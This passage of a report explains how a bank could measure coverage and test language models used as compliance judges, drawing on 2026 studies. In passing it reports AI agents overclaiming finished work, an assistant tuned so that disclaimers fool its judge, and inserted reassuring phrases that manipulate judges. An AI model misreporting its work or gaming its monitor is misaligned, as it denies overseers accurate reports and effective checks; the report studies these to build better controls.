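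Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and their intervals alongside any corrected estimate, and making weaker claims when the judge model is poor. The bank should also label fresh conversations after every change. A sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations is too small to prove a sensitivity of 90%, but it can help the bank decide when to investigate. If the bank investigates whenever it finds two or more misses, it will detect the fall to 50% about 72% of the time and investigate a healthy judge model about 9% of the time.

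## How coverage is defined and measured

These error rates apply to only one rule, and only to conversations that reach the judge model. The bank must also follow other rules, some conversations may never reach the judge model, and the tests may have left out whole kinds of conversation. People use "coverage" for all three problems, so a single coverage figure can hide two of them.

Suppose the bank reports 98% coverage for the month, because the judge model ruled on 98,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the assistant's log. The marketing team has also put the assistant on a messaging app through an outside vendor. Those conversations, about 12,000 a month, never enter the log. The bank's three ratios are:

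| Type of coverage | What the bank counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk coverage | 4 of its 6 listed obligations have a check | 67% |
| Input coverage | The tests include 9 of the 18 combinations of product and language | 50% |
| Traffic coverage | The judge model ruled on 98,000 of 112,000 live conversations | 87.5% |

An auditor can find the 2,000 missing conversations by comparing the judge model's records with the assistant's log. Finding the 12,000 requires a source outside the log, such as the vendor's invoices.

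The share of traffic covered can also be a poor guide to the share of breaches caught. If 0.5% of conversations on every channel contain a personal recommendation, and the judge model's sensitivity is 90%, the bank catches 441 of 560 breaches, or 79%. If the rate on the messaging app is 2% instead, the bank catches the same 441 breaches out of 740, or 60%.

### Which obligations have a check

Risk coverage starts with a list of what the assistant must and must not do. The bank sets its obligations against its checks:

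| Obligation | Judge model | Personal-data filter | Reviewers' monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no personal recommendations | Yes, miss rate measured | | Yes |
| Reveal nothing about other customers | | Yes, never tested | |
| Say nothing misleading about charges | | | Yes |
| Tell customers they are talking to an AI | | | Yes |
| Pass complaints to the complaints team | | | |
| Pass customers in financial difficulty to a person | | | |

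Four of the six rows have an entry, so coverage is 67%. Only one row has a check with a measured miss rate, so a stricter count gives 17%. Two of the four rely entirely on reviewers who read 200 conversations a month, or about 0.2% of the traffic. The empty rows are probably the most useful part of the matrix, because testing the existing checks would not reveal them. A bank that buys a general-purpose safety filter may find another empty row, since such filters often have no category for investment advice.

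*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to public benchmarks, comparing 194,955 questions from six of them with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) that developers of the most powerful models should assess. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question according to which of these 22 categories it tested. Its labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

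| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
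| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The benchmarks cover 17 of 22 categories (77%) if one question is enough to cover a category, and 12 (55%) if a category needs at least 100 questions.

The empty categories should be interpreted with care, because a sample of 597 questions would contain almost none from a category with 20 questions in the whole collection, so nobody knows how well the language model recognises rare categories. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues did not include SecureBio, a biology benchmark, among their six, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on it. They also acknowledge that companies run specialised evaluations, often confidentially. The result is therefore good evidence that little can be inferred about these risks from a high score on popular benchmarks, but weak evidence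 that nobody tests for them.

The choice of list can change the result just as much. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) measures how many of the Act's articles compliance checkers address. Its list includes the duties of high-risk providers in Articles 9 to 16 but omits Article 17 on quality management and Article 72 on monitoring after release. A checker could therefore achieve full coverage without mentioning either omitted article.

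### How NIST grades an assessment

Coverage also applies to an auditor's own work. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A, a guide to assessing security and privacy controls, has assessors examine evidence, interview people and test mechanisms. Each method has two attributes, depth and coverage, according to *800-53a*, an online copy of the guide. Depth is the rigour and level of detail of the work. *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, The Art of Service's summary of the current revision, defines coverage as the scope and breadth of the work, meaning how widely the assessor samples the things to be assessed. Both attributes can be basic, focused or comprehensive, depending on how much assurance the organisation needs.

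The bank's auditor could apply the grades like this:

| Grade | Depth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Compare the judge model's verdicts with the labels | A small representative sample |
| Focused | Also read the prompt and settings | Also add conversations about the riskiest products |
| Comprehensive | Also trace rulings through the code and logs | A large sample from every product and channel |

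The two grades are independent. An auditor might trace five rulings through every line of code, which is deep but narrow, or compare 5,000 verdicts with their labels without reading the prompt. An auditor can also cover the website comprehensively without knowing that the messaging app exists, so a high grade for the assessment does not imply high traffic coverage.

### Which inputs the tests reach

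The simplest measure of input coverage is a list of subgroups, like those in the PIC/S draft for medicines, with the number of test cases in each. Such a list can miss failures that occur only when subgroups overlap, which combinatorial testing is designed to find. For example, a check may work for pension questions and for long conversations, yet fail on long conversations about pensions.

Suppose the bank describes its conversations with five factors: product (6 values), the way the customer asks (5), length (4), language (3) and channel (3). Testing every combination would take 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 tests. Testing every pair of values from different factors takes far fewer. There are 30 pairs of a product and a way of asking, and each conversation can include only one of them, so the bank needs at least 30 tests. Thirty carefully chosen tests are enough, because each one also covers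 nine other pairs.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set. The bank's factors have 173 pairs of values, so a test set that includes 121 of them has 70% pairwise coverage. A set of 30 tests can include all 173 pairs but at most 300 (43%) of the 699 combinations of three values. Including all 699 takes at least 120 tests.

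The case for testing small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that about 40% of the failures in a web server were each caused by a single value, such as an overlong file name. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all failures are caused by one to six factors. It concludes that testing pairs is not enough, but testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive", though it isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

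This argument is much weaker for free text. "Pension, indirect question, ten turns, English, app" fits an enormous number of conversations, whereas "Linux, AMD processor, IPv4" describes a software test almost completely. If the judge model misses 30% of the breaches in which customers ask indirectly about pensions, a single test of that pair will still show no miss 70% of the time. To show a miss rate below 10% for each of the 30 pairs of product and way of asking, the bank needs 29 tests per pair without a miss, or 870 in all. If misses depend on something outside the five factors, such as sarcasm, full pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests will reveal them.

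Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much pairwise tests miss. They asked four small open-weight models 1,500 questions about photographs, testing each question under 400 combinations of image degradation, such as blurring, and text noise, such as typing errors. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each disturbance alone, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of their individual answers were wrong.

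Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test on each question:

| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Share of vulnerable questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% and 44% |
| Pairwise coverage | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% and 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% and 80% |

Choosing tests by pairwise coverage worked better here than choosing them at random, but choosing them based on where other models had failed worked much better. The exact figures apply only to these disturbances and small models, but a bank could copy the approach by keeping the conversations its earlier judge models failed on and testing similar ones first.

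Coverage did worse in a study of text systems. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a project of BMW and the Technical University of Munich, described prompts by features such as topic, slang and spelling errors, then looked for prompts that drew unsafe answers from six language models. Tests that covered combinations of four features found about as many failures as random tests, and the researchers saw "limited benefit from coverage-based guidance". STELLAR instead altered and recombined the prompts that came closest to causing a failure, and found about 2.5 times as many failures on average across the whole study.

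Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures, random testing found failures in more of the groups than STELLAR did on four of the six models. Searching for failures is probably better for a bank that wants examples for improving a prompt, but a broad random sample may be just as good for finding out what can go wrong.

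### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

No list of factors can show how many kinds of failure are still unknown, but the failures already recorded provide some evidence. Suppose the bank has found 200 breaches in a random sample of traffic and sorted them into types, such as "recommends a fund by name" or "compares two products and implies a choice". Twelve of the types appear exactly once.

If the bank removes one of the 200 breaches at random, there is a 12 in 200 chance that its type appears nowhere among the other 199. The next breach will be compared with 200 breaches instead of 199, so its chance of being a new type is nearly the same, about 6%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. With 500 breaches a month, the bank should expect about 30 of next month's breaches to be of types absent from its files.

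Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend the same calculation for deciding when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound because a type that appears once may be a known type that happened to turn up once. However, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

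The error can be large in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 200 breaches, the worst-case root mean squared error is about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6% estimate, though the error is often smaller.

The estimate also assumes that the breaches are independent draws from the traffic the bank cares about and that the bank sorts them consistently. Violations of these assumptions push it in different directions:

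| What goes wrong | Effect on the estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|
| Reviewers give every odd phrasing its own type | Too high |
| Reviewers put different problems under one heading | Too low |
| The file contains several near-copies of each breach | Too low, because few types appear only once |
| The file contains only breaches that the judge model caught | Usually too low, because the types it always misses never appear |
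| A new product or assistant brings new problems | Too low |

Many banks would probably make the fourth mistake, because flagged conversations are the easiest to collect. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) similarly warns that estimates from fuzzing, which tests a program with many machine-generated inputs, hold only for inputs that the generator can produce. The estimates can also fail when a fuzzing tool changes its search as it learns. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the tool would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by 15 minutes, but the tool reached 83.3%.

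Two teams can estimate the total number of types by working separately. Suppose one team finds 40 types of failure and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, so it seems to find about two thirds of all types. If 40 is two thirds of the total, there are about 60. In general:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

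Together, the teams have found 50 types, so about ten remain to be found. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones they catch again. A standard correction for small numbers gives an estimate of 59.5 types in total, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70.

The formula requires that the teams work independently, that each type is about equally easy to find, that the system stays the same, and that the teams can tell when they have found the same type. If both teams find the same obvious failures, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If neither team tests in Polish and 40 further types occur only in Polish, the teams will still estimate 60 types when the true total is about 100.

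Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams split the products between them, they will have few findings in common. If they describe five of the 20 shared types so differently that nobody matches them, the estimate rises from 60 to 80. Two teams may also be too few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a study of software inspections, says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. The two-team figure is best used to decide whether to keep looking. An estimate of 60 does not justify telling a regulator that only ten types remain.

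### Traffic that no log recorded

Capture–recapture can also estimate traffic coverage when every log is incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried this on AI agents, which call tools to take actions such as changing a customer's record. In each run, the test system replayed 24 recorded sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in total, while Theodoro shut down and restarted the software that delivered the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in no log or other record.

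One estimate combined the logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many apparently due to a laptop that went to sleep or ran low on battery. If those runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which no longer meets the standard Theodoro had set in advance.

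When the estimate used only the two delivered logs, it was 54 actions too low on average, and its interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so their remaining records matched closely. A bank might make the same mistake by comparing two logs that arrive through the same system.

Numbering every record does not solve the problem either. In a separate simulation, 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers. The range estimated from gaps in the numbering almost never contained the true total, while the range estimated by combining three logs contained it 93% of the time. That figure fell to 76% when agents could run many actions through a single script and no log listed those actions separately. Theodoro stresses that the output does not reveal such failures, so someone has to examine how the logs work.

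For the bank's messaging app, a complete count from outside the logs would be better than any estimate. The company that supplies the language model may bill for every call, including those from the messaging app. If so, the bank can compare the number of calls billed with its log. If the vendor pays for the model through its own account, the bank will have to ask the vendor for that number.

### Long lists of trivial cases

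A team can raise a coverage figure without reducing any risk. If the bank splits "make no personal recommendations" into separate rules for bonds, funds, shares, pensions and savings, the judge model covers all five. Risk coverage rises from 4 of 6 (67%) to 8 of 10 (80%), but complaints still go unaddressed.

This also happens without any intent to mislead. Prandi and colleagues counted 9,502 questions under "process multiple modalities", the ability to combine text with images or sound, which made it the best-covered capability in their study. But most were plain text questions that described something visual, such as a geometry problem without its diagram.

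Some coverage measures help find faults. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon and Chenouard (2026) studied programs that language models write from written task descriptions, and measured how much of the description a set of tests exercises. Tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by ordinary code coverage. However, STELLAR's results show that a coverage measure can also be almost useless as a guide, so a bank should check whether its own measure helps find more failures before setting targets for it.

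A better reply is to weight the items. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues for choosing remedies by how much of the total failure they address, instead of counting one per category. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas likewise point out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The bank can multiply the estimated number of breaches a month, which reflects exposure, by a severity score:

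| Obligation | Has a check | Breaches a month | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no personal recommendations | Yes | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Reveal nothing about other customers | Yes | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Say nothing misleading about charges | Yes | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Tell customers they are talking to an AI | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Pass on complaints | No | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Pass on customers in financial difficulty | No | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |

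The obligations with a check account for 3,610 of the total weight of 7,610, so coverage falls from 67% to 47%. Splitting the advice rule no longer helps, because its five parts share the same 500 breaches.

Changing a weight can change the coverage result. If a manager lowers the severity of ignoring customers in financial difficulty from 20 to 5, coverage returns to 67%. The bank should therefore fix the list and the weights before anyone calculates the result, as it fixes an acceptance criterion before a test, and publish the plain matrix alongside the weighted figure.

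The breach counts are also least reliable for ignored complaints, the most important breaches, because the bank has no check that counts them. Specialists could review a random sample of 1,000 conversations, but with 200 ignored complaints among 100,000 conversations a month, they would find about two.

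## Experiments on language models used as judges

The bank could fill the empty rows in its matrix with more judge prompts, one for complaints and one for customers in financial difficulty. Before relying on them, it should test whether a judge model repeats its verdicts, whether the verdicts are correct, and whether they depend on the rule and the evidence in the prompt. Researchers measured all three in 2026, mostly in regulated tasks, and a model that does well on one test can do badly on another.

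### Repeating the verdict

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) describes a large repeatability test at Workday, a company that sells human resources software. The test used two typical applications, one that turns managers' feedback into performance reviews and one that writes "career vision statements" for employees. Four language models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter model to Llama 3.1 405B, wrote 320 texts from 80 invented employee profiles. The same four models then judged the texts by answering yes-or-no questions about each one and giving a reason for each answer. Each model judged each text 90 times at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output vary least.

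The verdicts hardly changed. Average agreement ranged from 99.3% to 99.99% across applications and question types, though it fell to 88.6% for the smallest model on a question that combined several conditions.

The reasons varied far more. Shergadwala extracted the core of each reason (a number, a quotation or an assertion), grouped the ones that matched, and calculated the share in the largest group:

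| What the judge had to check | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Performance review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
| Career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Review has at least two project examples | 96% |
| Review includes the required phrase about growth areas | 99% |

For the 200-word limit, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs. A text has one length, so even if the most common count was always correct, about 81% of the recorded counts were wrong.

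Shergadwala suspects that judges often invent evidence to support a "yes". The experiment cannot confirm this, because it measured stability and did not compare the verdicts with correct answers. A judge that counts 112 words on one run and 127 on the next is right to pass a 120-word review both times, but similar errors could change the verdict on a 198-word review. The low scores for tone are harder to interpret, because the grouping was strict enough to separate 155 from 156 and may also have separated two wordings of the same reason.

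Verdicts are less stable when the choice is close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 general tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. The test was harsh because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, shuffled their order and used a higher temperature. On the median task only 4% to 6% of verdicts differed, but on more than a quarter of the tasks over 20% did. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, possibly because of the software that serves the model. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

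Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average. Voting makes verdicts more repeatable, but if the model is usually wrong about a conversation, the vote will be wrong too.

A newer model was fairly consistent on a task closer to compliance work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 examined 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review unfinished. It had to decide whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed to have finished. It judged each case eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed to finish or had only failed to mention the gap. Disagreements in the bank's own tests will probably cluster in a similar way, around hints that may or may not amount to a recommendation.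 A repeat run on ordinary chats would contain few such hints.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Percentage agreement can be high simply because nearly every verdict is the same. Suppose the bank runs its judge model twice on each of two batches of 100 conversations:

| | Few breaches | Many breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable both times | 97 | 49 |
| Flagged both times | 1 | 49 |
| Flagged in the first run only | 1 | 1 |
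| Flagged in the second run only | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 both subtract the agreement that would arise by chance:

score = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the chance agreement. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate C. Let p be the share of all verdicts that are "acceptable", which is 0.98 in the first batch.

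Kappa treats each verdict as a random draw at the observed rates, so chance agreement is C = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.9608. This is almost as high as the observed agreement of 0.98, so kappa is only (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. AC1 assumes that chance agreement arises only when the judge is uncertain. With two possible verdicts, that gives C = 2p(1 − p) = 0.0392 and a score of 0.98.

Statisticians call a low kappa despite near-perfect agreement the "kappa paradox". Shergadwala encountered it when judges assessed whether a headline began with an active verb. Their agreement was 99.80%, but kappa was 0.523 and AC1 was 0.996. Shergadwala therefore regards such low kappas as statistical artifacts and prefers AC1.

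In the first batch, each run flagged two conversations, but only one conversation was flagged in both. Half the flags from the first run disappeared on the second, which a reader could not infer from the AC1 of 0.98. A bank looking for rare breaches should therefore also report how many flagged conversations the judge model flags again. A judge that passed every conversation would have 100% agreement and an AC1 of 1, but its kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Shergadwala set kappa to 1 in such cases.

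### Accuracy on principles, stuffed text and unfamiliar settings

Some rules are broad principles, which makes it harder to say whether a verdict is right. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests language models as judges on two such rules from the FCA: that promotions must be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the Consumer Duty's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The four axes are accuracy, robustness to paraphrase, robustness to manipulation, and calibration. Sarkar fixed the scoring rubric before creating the benchmark's 168 fictional cryptoasset promotions.

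The main judge, an open-weight model called gpt-oss:120b, correctly assessed 96% of ordinary promotions under the first principle and 74% under the Consumer Duty. Paraphrasing reduced its accuracy less than manipulation did. To manipulate the judge, Sarkar inserted reassuring phrases such as "Client can absorb a total loss" into promotions that still broke the rules. Accuracy was then 92% under the first principle but fell to 27% under the Consumer Duty.

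There were only 28 of these manipulated promotions. The 27% figure fits four correct verdicts out of 15, in which case the true accuracy could be from about 8% to 55%. Even the top of that range is well below 74%, so the weakness is probably real. The bank could test its own judge model for it by adding "this is not a personal recommendation" to replies that plainly are personal recommendations.

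The judge's stated confidence was also unreliable, differing from its actual accuracy by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. Sarkar reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points by fitting a correction curve to 20 labelled promotions, a method called Platt scaling. A bank that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers would first need such a correction.

Sarkar's case that the model is at fault rather than the test is less convincing. The model used as a judge had also written the promotions, so Sarkar added a judge from a different model family. On the manipulated Consumer Duty promotions, the two judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but for two judges, was 0.16). But disagreement does not show which judge was right, and kappa was only 0.49 even on the ordinary Consumer Duty promotions. Sarkar also set all the labels without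 an outside expert.

The judge returned malformed output for 7% to 16% of the ordinary promotions, and Sarkar excluded these from the accuracy figures. If a tenth of verdicts are missing, 96% accuracy on the rest means that only 86% of promotions received a correct verdict.

Accuracy also changes with the setting. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember earlier tasks, used one judge to look for violations such as breaches of confidentiality:

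| Setting | Flags that were real violations | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from Enron, a failed energy company | 90% | 100% |
| Medical work | 67% | 100% |
| A registrar's office | 47% | 96% |

The judge missed almost no violations, but in the medical and registrar settings it often flagged normal professional work. An HR department that adopted a judge prompt because of the Enron result could have a very long review queue. It also could not use the Enron error rates to correct its own violation count.

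All these scores depend on the reference labels. When three financial experts labelled the test set for *FinGuard*, they initially agreed on 86.9% of labels. They revised 108 labels after discussion and discarded 30 items they could not settle. Discarding those items is sensible for a benchmark, but the bank can't discard conversations its lawyers disagree about, so its judge model will probably do worse on live traffic.

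Some researchers validate their judges on very little data. *EADC* (2026), a benchmark of legal compliance, describes its judge as reliable after a comparison with one legal expert on 36 responses. Even if the judge had matched the expert on all 36, its error rate could still have been 8%.

### Deleting or changing the rule

A judge model can give the right verdict without using the rule in its prompt. For example, it may have learned from its training data that sharing medical records is usually forbidden, or the case description may reveal the answer. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues tested this on up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas, including data protection, money laundering and platform policies. They left each case unchanged and deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not".

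| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts that changed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% |

Two of the models did slightly better without the rule. Replacing or reversing the rule changed more verdicts than removing it did, but at most 13.5% for any model. Llama Guard is a safety filter that the researchers adapted to a task it was not built for. It answered "compliant" about 98% of the time, so it would pass a repeatability test even though it was little better than chance.

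These results do not prove that the models ignore rules. Many cases were probably easy to decide from the description alone. The usual prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the important clause may have been missing. On a set of contract questions where the case and the rule were more closely linked, the same changes altered 32% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts, compared with 8% in the main test. All five models are small or old by current standards.

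Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked at the cases that each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. In these cases, substituting an unrelated rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, which the researchers take as a sign that models follow the rule when it matters. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had selected cases where removing the rule changed the verdict, so replacing it with an unrelated one would tend to change the verdict too. Given how often each model gave each verdict, 67% to 72% would have changed by chance, and the difference from chance was clearly significant for only one model.

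The researchers tried telling the models to quote the relevant clause before ruling, but no model improved significantly on the cases where verdicts had stayed the same after every change to the rule. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those cases fell by 2.8 points.

The limits of overall accuracy matter most to a bank when a rule changes. Suppose a judge model is right about 920 of 1,000 conversations, and a new rule reverses the correct answer for 50 of them. If the model was right about 46 of those 50 under the old rule and keeps applying it, it now gets only the other four right. Its overall accuracy falls from 92% to about 88%. That drop might pass for normal variation, even though the model is now wrong about nearly every conversation the new rule affects.

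The bank can test for this with a rule that the model cannot have learned. It could temporarily forbid naming its bond fund, then have the model judge conversations that name the fund without recommending it. Every verdict should change from acceptable to breach. This is better than deleting the rule because the bank knows the right verdict in advance.

### Removing the evidence

A judge model may also cite evidence that has no influence on its verdict. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) examined this in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, where software produces many alerts and investigators decide which to pursue. They had language models dismiss, monitor or escalate alerts from synthetic bank data, giving reasons and citing evidence. They then removed an important piece of cited evidence and ran the model again. To pass, the model had to stop citing the missing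 item and change its reasons or decision in the expected direction.

| Design | Citations that pointed to real evidence | Passed the removal test | Suspicious alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 39% | 60% |
| Model with retrieved documents | 96% | 57% | 73% |
| The same, with checks on altered evidence | 98% | 76% | 75% |

When the model was given retrieved documents, almost all of its citations were real, but it failed the removal test 43% of the time. An auditor who checked only that the cited documents existed would have missed these failures.

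The best design did better partly because its developers built similar tests into it. It alters the evidence during normal operation and keeps only the explanations that respond properly, so its high score on the removal test is less surprising than it would be for the other two designs. Torres and colleagues do not name the models or report confidence intervals, and they say that such tests cannot prove a decision correct. The best design still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts.

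A verdict can be sound even if it stays the same after evidence is removed. If a customer has made six cash deposits just below a reporting threshold, the alert should probably stand after testers remove one of them. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which removals should change the verdict. They should also include edits that should not change it, such as listing equivalent transactions in another order.

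### Dividing the work between code and judge

Shergadwala recommends using code to check every condition it can verify, such as a word limit, file format or exact phrase, and reserving judge models for tone and meaning. This is clearly right for word limits, since a line of code gives the same correct count every time and takes almost no compute. Payzun and colleagues likewise want judge models in finance to be used alongside deterministic checks and expert review.

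Many compliance rules depend on both what is said and the order of events. Suppose the bank requires that once a customer mentions financial difficulty, the assistant must hand them to a person before the conversation ends. Code cannot easily recognise a hint that someone is struggling to pay the rent. Shergadwala left conditional rules like this out of the study because, when there is no handover, a judge may be unable to tell whether one was due.

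Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, split such rules in two. A language model labels the events at each step, and code keeps track of what the rule still requires. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the bank, it might work like this:

| Turn | Event that the model labels | What the code still requires |
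|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 4 | Customer mentions difficulty | A handover before the end |
| 9 | None | A handover before the end |
| 12 | Conversation ends | Too late, so the code reports a violation |

The experiments compared a method that combines code and small models that only label events with judge models that read the whole log. The logs recorded AI agents in a delivery-planning task, a cooking game and simulated science experiments. The small models and code matched or beat much larger models acting as judges. Giving the judges a correct list of events did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably with the order of events.

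A separate experiment, which supports this, asked models whether one event ever followed another in an artificial log. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell when the rule was more complicated.

The main comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Alamdari and colleagues generated the correct answers by running the same code on perfect labels. The unfairness is limited, because a precise rule about order has only one right answer once the events are known. The settings were also very different from banking, and the judges had no outside tools. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, or write a script to track the order of events. If it writes a script, the bank may as well write and approve one itself,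 so that an auditor can read it.

Code does not correct wrong labels. If a model labels each turn correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it labels all ten turns of a ten-turn conversation correctly about 90% of the time. If the model misses the customer's remark about the rent, the code never requires a handover.

Running code before the judge can make a check less accurate. Sarkar tested a design in which a keyword counter ruled on the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to the judge. Under the "fair, clear and not misleading" principle, this design was 94% accurate on ordinary promotions, almost as good as the judge alone. It got every manipulated promotion wrong. Counting words like "fair" does not verify that a promotion is fair, and the counter treated all of these promotions as clear cases, so none reached the judge. The judge alone was right on 92% of them.

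The bank could divide its own conditions like this:

| Condition | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives the standard notice that it is an AI | Code looks for the exact wording |
| A quoted charge is correct | A model finds the figure and code compares it with the price list |
| A customer in difficulty reaches a person before the end | A model labels the events and code checks their order |
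| A reply amounts to a personal recommendation | A judge model, with specialists reading samples of what it passes and flags |

### Whether stable reasons matter

An auditor could reasonably accept a judge model that reaches the right verdict but gives a different reason each time. The bank's control is meant to flag personal recommendations, and the miss rate and false alarm rate measure whether it does. Two compliance officers who agree about a conversation will also explain their reasons differently. A model's written reason may not describe how it reached its verdict, so requiring identical reasons could reward stock phrases.

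Examining a judge model's reasons matters most when the bank has few real breaches to test with. If every breach in the test set mentions a fund by name, a model that only looks for fund names would get a perfect score and then fail on live traffic. Its reasons might reveal the problem in time. Other people may also rely on the reasons. An AML investigator has to document why an alert was closed, and a false statement in that record is an error even when the verdict is right. A manager might also repeat the model's criticism to an employee.

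Correct verdicts should be enough unless someone uses the judge's reasons. In that case, each reason must also be true and support the verdict, but it need not be the same every time. Shergadwala's measure is therefore useful as a warning sign but is a poor acceptance criterion.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs because it separately measures the judge's accuracy, its agreement over five repeated calls, and whether its critique supports its verdict. A second language model decides whether the critique is consistent with the verdict, so a person should check some of that model's decisions. Code can check any numbers and quotations in the critique.

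### What changes in live use

Breaches are far more common in these experiments than in most live traffic. Sadhu and colleagues used equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant cases in most areas. *CompliBench* (2026) tests judges on 318 airline, healthcare and insurance dialogues, which average 3.7 violations each. At the bank, where only one conversation in 200 contains a breach, a judge model that scores reasonably well on a balanced test could still raise mostly false alarms.

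The text in these experiments also differs from the text in real use. Shergadwala used invented profiles because confidentiality rules excluded real employee data, and Torres and colleagues faced a similar shortage of bank data. Real customers misspell product names, change the subject and refer to conversations they had last month.

The assistant may also adapt to the judge. Developers who keep revising it until the judge model stops flagging its replies may add disclaimers without reducing the advice it gives. Sarkar inserted misleading phrases deliberately, but ordinary development could produce them without anyone intending to cheat. A fixed set of test cases can't show how quickly that would happen.

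These experiments also did not measure what reviewers do with the flags. A reviewer who reads several false alarms for every real breach may start closing flags after a glance, and the bank would then miss breaches that its judge model had flagged.

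## Experiments on safety filters in specialised settings

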